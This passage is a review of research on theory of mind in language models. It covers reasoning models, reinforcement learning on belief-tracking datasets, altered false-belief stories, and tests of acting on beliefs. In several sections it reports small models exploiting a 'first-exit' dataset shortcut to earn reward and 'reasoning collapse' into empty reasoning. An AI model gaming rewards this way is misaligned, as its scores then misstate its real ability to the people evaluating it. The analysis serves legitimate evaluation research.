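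Reasoning has a similar effect on a broad set of other tasks. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of the four models, scored 71 with reasoning and 55 without it on an index of general benchmarks. Reasoning closed 36% of the gap between 55 and 100, but the model used more than 20 times as many tokens. The comparison is rough because the HopToM figure averages four models and the index covers many subjects.

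Scores on the hardest tests have still risen further in mathematics than in theory of mind. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, though he had predicted 32% by the end of the year. On the theory-of-mind benchmark FANToM, the best score in Frei's 2026 rerun was 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for graduate students.

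The FANToM score makes the lag behind mathematics look larger than it is, because one wrong answer fails a whole set of questions. Gemini 3 Flash also did well on Hi-ToM. On HopToM, the four models did far better than people who could not reread the stories, but even with thinking on they missed about 40% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions. Theory-of-mind scores have kept pace with mathematics scores on some older tests, but not on whole FANToM conversations or on questions that depend on four or five separate events.

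## Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions

If reasoning training adds little to theory of mind only because it includes few social questions, training on theory-of-mind questions should help. Several teams have tried this on small open models. Scores rise steeply on the kinds of question used in training, sometimes past those of much larger models, but do not always improve on other tests.

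### How the reward works

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, each with its reasoning and final answer inside separate markers. A program gave a response 0.1 for using the markers correctly and another 1 if the answer was also correct. A response with faulty markers scored 0, even if its answer was correct.

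Training then compares each response's reward r with the average for the batch:

advantage = (r − batch average) / batch standard deviation

Suppose that in a batch of 64 responses, 24 are right and earn a reward of 1.1 each, 36 are wrong and earn 0.1, and 4 have faulty markers and earn 0. The average reward is (24 × 1.1 + 36 × 0.1) / 64, or about 0.47. Training makes every word of a response more likely if its reward is above this average and less likely if it is below, so only the right responses are reinforced. Since the reward depends only on the format and the answer, a lucky guess reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

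Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used a similar scheme. Each response gained or lost 1 point for its format and 2 for its answer, and the program compared it with 15 other responses to the same question. These differences probably matter little, since Zhong and colleagues, who gave 1 point each for format and answer, found that changing the size of the rewards hardly affected their results.

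### Large gains for very small models

Lu and colleagues trained five models on 2,000 new questions from Hi-ToM's story generator, none above the third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on the correct answers without any reasoning. The table gives results for two of the five models. "Before" means the instruction-tuned model with a chain-of-thought prompt.

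| Model and training | New fourth-order questions | Original Hi-ToM | ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before | 23.8% | 30.3% | 29.4% |
| 0.5B, reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 70.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.5B, SFT | 88.2% | 81.0% | 77.8% |
| 7B, before | 28.8% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 82.8% | 83.3% | 74.0% |
| 7B, SFT | 94.0% | 87.3% | 80.9% |

On the fourth-order questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored far higher than GPT-4o (46.2%) and DeepSeek-V3 (58.7%). Supervised fine-tuning scored higher than reinforcement learning in 18 of the 25 combinations of model and test. A model can evidently learn to answer these questions without writing out any reasoning.

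The fourth-order test may not be fully independent of the training data. Lu and colleagues generated 600 questions at each of Hi-ToM's five orders, which suggests 600 stories with one question at each order, and set aside only the fourth-order questions for testing. If so, the models had already trained on easier questions about the same stories. This overlap can't account for most of the improvement, because scores on the original Hi-ToM stories also rose by 30 to 50 points.

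Reinforcement learning lowered the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by only 0.3 to 2.8 points. After SFT, the scores dropped almost to zero. A likely reason is that SFT had taught the models to reply with just an answer, which works poorly for problems with several steps.

The smaller models also stopped reasoning in any useful sense. The responses of the 1.5-billion-parameter model became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. In one sample, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's entire reasoning was the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and report it in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

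They are more positive about a 7-billion-parameter model built for long texts, which continued to write full explanations and reached 94.5% on the fourth-order questions. When they removed the concluding sentence from its reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. But removing the conclusion doesn't always remove the answer. In their sample story, the question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks a tomato is. The correct answer, the red envelope, already appears in the second sentence of the model's reasoning as the place where Ella thinks the tomato is.

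The same model gets a much simpler ToMi story wrong. Ava leaves the dining room, and then Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle. The model puts these events in the wrong order and concludes that Emily expects Ava to look in the bottle. One example can't show how common such errors are, but a model that could reliably follow four nested beliefs should seldom make this one.

### Why the hardest questions became the easiest

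Sarangi and Salam trained versions of their model on different orders of Hi-ToM question, using 900 questions for each version. The last row of the table gives the calculated score, explained below, for a model that always answered with the place where the object was when the first character left.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chain-of-thought prompt) | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
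| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| First-exit shortcut, calculated | 39% | 61% | 78% | 90% |

The model trained on the first three orders did best on the fourth, which was not in its training data. Sarangi and Salam consider this the strongest evidence that the model had exploited a pattern in the data. They do not identify the pattern, but the way Hi-ToM is built suggests one.

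Five characters leave a room one after another, and the answer to a nested question is where the object was when the first of the named characters left. A first-order question names one of the five at random, so it names the first of the five to leave 1/5 of the time. A fourth-order question names four of them and includes that character 4/5 of the time. A model that ignores the names and always gives the object's location at the first exit is therefore right much more often on fourth-order questions than on first-order ones.

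It is also right whenever nobody moved the object between the first exit and the one that matters. Hi-ToM's generator decides at random whether each character moves the object, so the chance that any one character leaves it in place is 1/2. At the fourth order, if the first to leave is not among the four names, the second must be, and the shortcut still works if that character moved nothing:

4/5 + (1/5 × 1/2) = 90%

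At the first order, the named character is equally likely to be any of the five, and every extra character who leaves before the question's answer is settled halves the shortcut's chance of success:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) / 5 = 39%

The same method gives 61% and 78% for the second and third orders. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 4 to 9 points below the shortcut at every order, as one would expect if it had learned little besides the shortcut. It did worse on first-order questions than it had before training.

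The model trained on first-order questions has the opposite problem. It may have learned to find where the object was when one named character left, and to ignore the other names in a longer question. If it always chose the outermost character, it would answer every first-order question correctly, but only 65%, 51% and 43% of second-, third- and fourth-order questions. The model's actual scores are lower but fall in the same way.

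The model trained on three orders must have learned more than the first-exit shortcut, since it scored 73.3% at the first order, where the shortcut alone would score 39%. If it worked out the right answer 56% of the time and otherwise used the shortcut, it would score 73%, 83%, 90% and 96% at the four orders, close to its actual scores. Other mixtures of skill and shortcut could fit about as well.

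Nobody has directly tested whether the models used this shortcut, so it remains an inference. The calculation applies only to stories with one chapter and no messages, whereas longer stories include chapters in which not everyone takes part. This difference matters, because the fourth-order answer should match the first-order answer at least 40% of the time in the simple stories, but He and colleagues report 22% for the whole benchmark. The close match between the shortcut and the model trained on fourth-order questions may therefore be partly coincidence.

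A direct test would use only fourth-order questions that leave out the first character to exit, in stories where the next character moved the object. A model that relies on the shortcut would get nearly all of them wrong.

Until someone runs that test, first-order scores are the better guide to whether a model tracks beliefs, because the shortcut helps least on first-order questions. Training on the first three orders raised the first-order score by 7.5 points and the fourth-order score by 60. The scores are consistent with 120 questions at each order, so the 7.5-point gain could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues report a rise from 23.8% to 85.8%, but this is also on fourth-order questions, where a high score is the weakest evidence that a model tracks beliefs.

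### Little transfer from Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM

Sarangi and Salam also trained a separate model on each of the seven combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Each model improved greatly on the datasets it was trained on. Training on a single dataset raised the score on that dataset from 44.4% to 82.9% for Hi-ToM, from 27.0% to 91.5% for FANToM and from 57.5% to 85.1% for ExploreToM.

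The seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, which none of them had trained on. The original model scored 59.2% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The test had about 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and a small gain could have gone undetected. But the models showed no sign of progress even on second-order questions about an object's exact location, which are the most similar to the Hi-ToM questions. They scored 39–46% on these, compared with 44% before training.

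The results on FANToM are more surprising because the conversations were of the same kind as in training. The models had trained on questions with two options, mostly about false beliefs. The original model scored 27.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must usually have answered as if absent characters knew what they had missed. A model could correct this just by learning to prefer the other option. When Sarangi and Salam instead asked for a list of everyone who knew something, the FANToM-trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below the original's 43.0%. If it had learned to work out who was present, it should have done better on both kinds of question.

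### Training on data without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues argue that the training data caused the problem. In their audit, they had found shortcuts in all three datasets that Sarangi and Salam used, but none in OpenToM or ToMATO. They trained the same Qwen model on OpenToM by SFT and by two kinds of reinforcement learning, one with written reasoning and one without.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
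|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| SFT on answers | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 78.7% | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning did best on OpenToM and was the only method that improved scores on both of the other tests. Its lead over SFT on OpenToM came from second-order questions (87.7% against 77.3%) and questions about attitudes (76% against 65%). The two methods tied at 95% on first-order questions. When the team trained on first-order questions only, reinforcement learning also generalized better to second-order questions (74.3% against 65.3%).

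The models trained by reinforcement learning also depended less on the original wording. The team changed a detail in each story so that the right answer changed, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". The score after reinforcement learning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, and the score after SFT fell from 83.1% to 66.0%.

The evidence for transfer between datasets is weaker. Scores rose 9 points on ExploreToM, but a model could improve there just by getting better at noticing the last container mentioned. ToMATO is the more convincing test, and scores on it rose only 2.9 points.

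To test how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained on ExploreToM and tested on Hi-ToM. The score on ExploreToM rose to about 95% whichever method they used, but the score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. SFT also slightly outscored reinforcement learning with reasoning on ExploreToM. Learning to reason first adds little when a simple rule is enough, which may explain why Lu and colleagues, who trained on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, found no advantage for reinforcement learning.

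However, which method wins evidently depends on the choice of model and the details of the training as well as on shortcuts. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), one version of reinforcement learning beat two versions of SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With the largest model, it won by 19 points on Hi-ToM (65.6% against 46.7%), even though Hi-ToM has the most serious shortcut.

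### Harder questions and rewards for reasoning

If rewarding only the answer encourages shortcuts, a developer can also reward the reasoning, or write questions that are hard to answer with shortcuts. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) did both in *Social-R1*. They wrote 800 difficult multiple-choice questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and other mental states. People answered 89% correctly, and OpenAI's o3 answered 59% correctly. The team trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 700 of the questions.

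Their reward has five parts. Besides checking the format and the answer, it scores the structure of the reasoning, its content and its length:

reward = format × length × [2 × answer + w × (structure + content)]

GPT-4o judges structure by checking whether the reasoning first identifies social cues, then interprets them, then considers the characters' goals, and only then picks an answer. A separate model judges content by checking whether each step fits the story. The weight w increases during training so that the model first learns to answer correctly. The length term penalizes repetition and favours reasoning of roughly 400 to 2,500 tokens. It multiplies the rest of the reward, so a correct answer with very long reasoning receives little reward.

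The table shows the average score on six tests not used in training and the score on one of them, Hi-ToM. The six tests cover social common sense, emotions, motives and white lies as well as beliefs.

| Training | 4B, six tests | 4B, Hi-ToM | 8B, six tests | 8B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 56.2% | 61.4% | 55.0% |
| Answer reward only | 68.0% | 52.8% | 73.6% | 62.3% |
| Full reward | 72.7% | 65.8% | 75.6% | 70.8% |

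For the larger model, rewarding correct answers alone produced 12 of the 14 points gained on the six tests, so the new questions seem to have mattered more than supervising its reasoning. For the smaller model, the other rewards contributed over a third of the gain, and without them its Hi-ToM score fell.

One story shows what the extra rewards are meant to prevent. Grimmo, a robot, lives underground among glowing fungi and has never seen the sky or a human. He stretches out his arms and spins, and the question is what he might be imitating. The options are a cloud, a planet, a dancer and a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind. The 8-billion-parameter model trained only on answers goes straight to the options and leans towards the dancer, because the story compares his movements to one. The fully trained model starts from what Grimmo could have seen and picks the mushroom. (Wind in an underground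 cave is a little odd, but the other three options are clearly impossible.)

The improvement on Hi-ToM may come more from shorter reasoning than from better social reasoning. Without the length reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning was about 3.5 times as long and its Hi-ToM score was 62.7%, hardly better than with the answer reward alone. When Gong and colleagues capped the original model's thinking at 1,500 tokens, it scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM without any extra training, almost the same as the fully trained model's 70.8%. The two teams used different prompts and possibly different output limits, so the match may be a coincidence. A fair baseline for Wu and colleagues' results would be the original model with its thinking capped.

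The original model was also a weak baseline on MotiveBench, a test about people's motives. It scored 68.8% with thinking on and 79.3% with thinking off. Training with the answer reward raised its score to 88.9%, but about half of the gain over 68.8% may come from fixing a problem with its long reasoning. The gains on some other tests are harder to explain this way. On SimpleToM, which asks what characters know and what they will do as a result, turning thinking off lowered the original model's score, and the answer reward alone raised it from 61.8% to 94.3%.

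### Whether the studies conflict

The titles and conclusions of these papers seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a small model a general theory of mind, but their results disagree much less. For models trained using reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the table lists tests on datasets they had not trained on.

| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before → after |
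|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Hi-ToM stories, ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7 → 74.0 |
| Sarangi and Salam | Qwen2.5-7B | Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM | OpenToM | 59.2 → 59.4 |
| Sarangi and Salam | Qwen2.5-7B | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 44.4 → 37.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6 → 35.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 → 70.4 |
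| Wu and colleagues, answer reward only | Qwen3-8B | New hard questions | Hi-ToM | 55.0 → 62.3 |

Model size does not explain the differences, because the first five rows use models of the same size. Two teams ran nearly the same experiment, training on ExploreToM and testing on Hi-ToM, and both found that scores fell by 7 or 8 points.

The similarity between training and test data explains more. Lu and colleagues found a large gain on ToMi, but ToMi and Hi-ToM both consist of script-generated stories, with almost the same short sentences about people entering rooms and moving objects. OpenToM's stories are longer and more natural, and its questions are more varied. A model that has learned to read Hi-ToM's sentences can use that skill on ToMi but not on OpenToM.

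The choice of training data probably matters too, though the experiments don't establish that shortcuts are the reason. Zhong and colleagues used more varied questions than Sarangi and Salam, but they also used more training examples (about 2,800, against 900 per dataset) and a learning rate 40 times as high. Any of these differences could have helped transfer. Wu and colleagues' new questions are both varied and hard, and their models, unlike the others, had already undergone reasoning training.

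No team has trained a model on ToMATO alone and tested it on OpenToM. Neither dataset has known shortcuts, and the result could be compared directly with the flat scores of Sarangi and Salam. A second experiment could train models on equally varied questions with and without a built-in shortcut, which would separate the effect of shortcuts from that of variety. Even a clear gain on these written questions would not show whether the training helps the people who use the models.

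## Altered stories and tests in which the model must act

A model may score higher because it tracks characters' beliefs better, or because it has learned to recognize a familiar kind of story and give the usual answer. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by changing stories so that the usual answer is wrong, and by testing whether models that can state a character's belief also use it when choosing an action.

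### Small changes to familiar stories

In one of Kosinski's stories, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The answer is jam, because Anna knows only what the label says. Ullman (2023) made containers like this one transparent in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Anna can now see the ice cream, so the answer should be ice cream. In other altered stories, the character cannot read the label, or she wrote the wrong label herself.

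*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 still gave the label a probability of 95% in Ullman's transparent version. It also reports that Shapira, Levy and colleagues tried such changes more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the transparent-container questions right. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the models mostly answered as if Anna could not see inside, rather than at random.

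To find out which step GPT-4 was missing, Pi and colleagues added a few words at a time to 14 of the transparent-container stories and collected 20 answers to each version.

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing except "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what it says | 27% |
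| Anna looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

The fourth and last versions differ by only a word or two, so extra length can't explain the jump to 90%. GPT-4 could evidently work out what Anna liked once the story said she knew the contents, but it did not infer that she knew them because she had looked. GPT-4o later showed a similar weakness, since most of its gain from thought-tracing came from asking what a character could perceive. GPT-4's result is evidence against pure pattern matching, but the last version also spares the model from inferring what someone knows from what they see, which is a large part of theory of mind.

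### Newer models on new altered stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023 and newer models may have been trained on them, so De Haan and colleagues wrote new ones. Their results cover seven stories, each with a different change and two questions. An answer earned a full point if it was right and the reasoning was sound, and half a point if it came close or if the model changed its answer when asked to explain. The last column leaves out two stories that almost every model failed.

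| Model | All 14 questions | Without the two hardest stories (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude, thinking off | 7 | 7 |

In one of the two hardest stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room, and the model has to say where he will look for the flower. The expected answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. Claude, with thinking on, called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Every other model also scored zero on this story. In the other hard story, Lin moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 scored above zero, earning two half points.

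De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are hard because a reader has to picture the scene, which people do without effort. The wording may matter as much. Both stories end by saying that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which suggests the old location. Also, someone who can already see a flower has no need to look for it. Some people might well answer "the chest" too. De Haan and colleagues did not test people, and *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* notes that researchers generally assume such changes make no difference to them. Without human answers to the same stories, the zeros are weak evidence that the models lack something people have.

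The three-point gap between Claude's two modes is more informative, but it consists entirely of half marks. Without thinking, Claude earned six half points on the other five stories and never scored zero. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes", and then reads the label. Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that Jake had just put the toys in himself and would know not to trust his own false label.

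The claim that reasoning training adds robustness rather than a new ability rests on evidence like this. Claude could find the right answer without thinking first, but a misleading detail led it to answer wrongly. Thinking made little difference on the standard tests that van Duijn and colleagues had given to children, which contain less misleading text. Claude got full marks on the Sally-Anne stories in both modes, and on the Imposing Memory test it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

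The claim still rests on very few items, with only one story for each change. The test also differed slightly between the two modes. The researchers asked for an explanation only when thinking was off, and graded the thinking itself when it was on. Asking "Why?" may prompt a model to change its answer as if it had been wrong, which could raise a wrong answer's score or lower a right one's to half a point. Claude with thinking off is also not a base model, as de Haan and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison can't isolate what reasoning training added.

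### One problem in two settings

A more demanding test keeps the structure of a problem and changes everything else. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind has to be a single model of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. It should give systematic predictions, apply in different settings, and work in both directions, from mental states to actions and back.

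In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o reads what Jason likes and what he believes is in each container, and predicts which one he will open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations and compared the predictions with those of a simple program that weighs Jason's beliefs, tastes and the effort of walking.

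In this test, Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes and the basket contains something he does. Only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes meet this condition, so a model that always answers "box" is right 85% of the time. However, GPT-4o's answers matched those of the full program more closely than those of a program that always chose the box, which suggests that its answers depended partly on Jason's beliefs and tastes.

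The second setting is a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. The waiting time replaces the walk and the genres replace the fruit. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, whereas they should match almost perfectly if it used one general model of behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to infer the mental state from the action, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

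Muchovej and colleagues treat the settings as logically equivalent, but they differ in whether someone can avoid what they dislike. If Jason dislikes oranges and the box contains both fruits, he can take an apple, whereas a festival visitor who dislikes romance has to sit through all of an action romance and might sensibly wait for the pure action film. Some of the mismatch could therefore reflect good judgement. People's answers in both settings would show how much, but the researchers avoided using people as the standard because a model might have a theory of mind that differs from ours.

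Their last test checks whether GPT-4o's predictions match its inferences, and does not depend on the two settings being equivalent. For example, if GPT-4o reads that Jason walked to the basket and infers that he likes only apples and thinks the box contains only oranges, it should also predict that a person with those tastes and beliefs will go to the basket. GPT-4o was not reliably consistent in this way in either setting. The researchers expected nearly perfect agreement and conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, but imperfect agreement is not enough to support that conclusion.

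They ran the tests in November 2024 and used the probabilities of GPT-4o's answers, without a chain of thought, so the results describe how one non-reasoning model answers immediately. Giving the same problems to DeepSeek-V3 and R1, or to one model with thinking on and off, would show whether reasoning makes predictions more consistent across settings. That would test the robustness claim better than a few altered stories.

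### Stating a belief and using it

Consistency also matters within a single story, which *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests with two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Language models generated the benchmark's 1,147 stories, and three annotators approved each one. The stories avoid verbs such as "sees" and "thinks" because these can give away the answer or push a model towards one answer whatever the character saw, as "thinks" did with OLMo 2.

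| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question. GPT-4o nearly always answers correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but it usually judges her as if she did.

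The last four models in the table are reasoning models. R1 and o1-preview did best, but o1 and GPT-5 predicted behaviour slightly worse than GPT-4.5, which does not reason before answering. The comparison again depends on the baseline. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o scored 62.8% on behaviour and 39.2% on judgement, better than o1 and almost level with GPT-5.

One of GPT-4o's step-by-step answers shows why thinking may not be enough. In the story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because a snake is dangerous, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When Gu and colleagues added an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of, GPT-4o's scores rose to 87.4% on behaviour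 and 86.7% on judgement, higher than those of any reasoning model in the table. GPT-4o can therefore use a character's ignorance to predict behaviour, but tends not to consider it without a reminder.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports a similar pattern in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Reminding the model of its own answer about what the character knew raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Briefly training it on a solved question from a similar story raised the score only to 37.1%, and doing both raised it to 69.7%. Putting the solved question in the prompt raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had learned to apply what it knew about the character, both scores should have risen.

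SimpleToM has no true-belief control, meaning stories in which the main character knows the hidden fact. A model that assumes every character is ignorant could therefore get every answer right. o1-preview, which scored highest on the behaviour questions, tended strongly to treat characters as mistaken on ParaphrasedToMi, and the same tendency would help it on SimpleToM. Adding true-belief stories would show how much of its lead comes from tracking what characters know.

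Like language models, people sometimes fail to use what they know about someone else's view. Gu and colleagues cite a laboratory task in which participants follow the instructions of a "director" who cannot see all the objects, and often choose an object hidden from the director. On a sample of 50 SimpleToM stories, though, people's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did, so the objection that people also fail is weaker here than it is for the stories about Adu's flower.

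### Responding to a partner

In all these tests, the model answers questions about a character. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) instead made the model a participant. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what a partner will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. If that move is rock, the model should soon settle on paper.

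The researchers measure how well a model responds by its regret, the reward that the best possible play would have earned minus the reward the model earned. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. The last column of the table converts their regret figures into wins minus losses over 100 rounds, where perfect play scores 100 and random play averages 0.

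| Llama 2 model | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 95.6% | 3 |
| 7B chat | 94.3% | 10 |
| 13B base | 96.7% | −2 |
| 13B chat | 93.7% | 11 |
| 70B base | 96.8% | 3 |
| 70B chat | 92.1% | 14 |

Every model predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played little better than at random. If the 70B chat model had always chosen the move that beats the one it predicted, its margin would have been about 88 instead of 14.

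At each size, the base model predicted better and the chat model responded better. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive, since instruction tuning favours interactive decisions and moves a model away from its original task of predicting what comes next. The result also fits van Duijn and colleagues' cooperation hypothesis. However, only the difference in prediction is well established, because the 95% intervals for regret overlap at all three sizes. For the 70B models, these intervals correspond to margins of about 0 to 28 for the chat version and −4 to 10 for the base version.

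The high prediction scores are also weak evidence of theory of mind. An opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs worth tracking, and a model can predict its moves by continuing a list of identical items, which pretraining teaches it to do. A program that only counted past moves predicted 97.4% of them. The poor play is more striking, but it may have nothing to do with other minds. Llama 2 might do just as badly at choosing between slot machines when only one ever pays out. Running that version as a control would show whether the model has trouble responding to a partner or acting on any prediction.

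### Conversations with users

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* examines whether raising models' scores on written tests makes them better at helping people. It uses two prompts and two kinds of training. One prompt tells the model to anticipate the user's needs and likely next questions, and the other tells it to consider the user's point of view before answering. The training methods are supervised fine-tuning on ExploreToM stories rewritten in the first person, and reinforcement learning by the method of Lu and colleagues. The researchers applied all four methods to Llama 3.1 8B and all except reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

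Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score on a written test, a first-person version of ToMi, from 60.5% to 80.6%. The table shows how the four versions of Llama compared with the original in conversation. ChatBench simulates users who need help with mathematics, physics and moral questions. The counselling and emotional-support scores are averages over seven qualities, such as empathy, clarity and safety. The last row comes from a study with 100 participants, about half of whom compared the versions of Llama.

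| Test | Original | "Anticipate" prompt | "Perspective" prompt | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBench, accuracy | 71.4% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Counselling | 7.37 | 7.39 | 7.49 | 7.36 | 7.38 |
| Emotional support | 7.45 | 7.50 | 7.53 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| Reply ranked first | 19.2% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 11.3% |

The 20-point gain on ToMi did not carry over to conversation. With reinforcement learning, the counselling score rose by 0.01 points, which is not statistically significant, and the other three results fell. Reinforcement learning also lowered Llama's rating for ethical conduct by 0.35 points in counselling and 0.40 in emotional support, and both drops were statistically significant. None of the methods reliably improved code or document editing.

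The prompts worked better with GPT-4o, raising its counselling score from 7.37 to 7.58. But the "anticipate" prompt also includes an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which might raise the score without improving the model's understanding of the user. A prompt with only the tone instruction would be a useful control.

In the user study, each participant picked a personal topic, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and talked to the models for three rounds. After each round, they ranked the anonymous replies, and the conversation continued from the top-ranked one. Participants did not consistently prefer any version of either model. They ranked the Llama version trained with reinforcement learning first less often than any other Llama version, but its average rank was almost the same as the original's.

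These results are good evidence that existing methods for raising theory-of-mind scores do little for users, but weaker evidence that tracking beliefs is of no use to an assistant. Llama's reinforcement learning used Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, which both have known shortcuts, so its higher score may not reflect better belief tracking. The tasks also seldom depend on a difference between what the user knows and what the model knows. In ChatBench, for example, getting the right answer depends mostly on the mathematics or physics. A more direct test would give the assistant a fact that the user has missed, such as a colleague's change to a shared file, and measure how often the assistant mentions it before the user acts on the old version.
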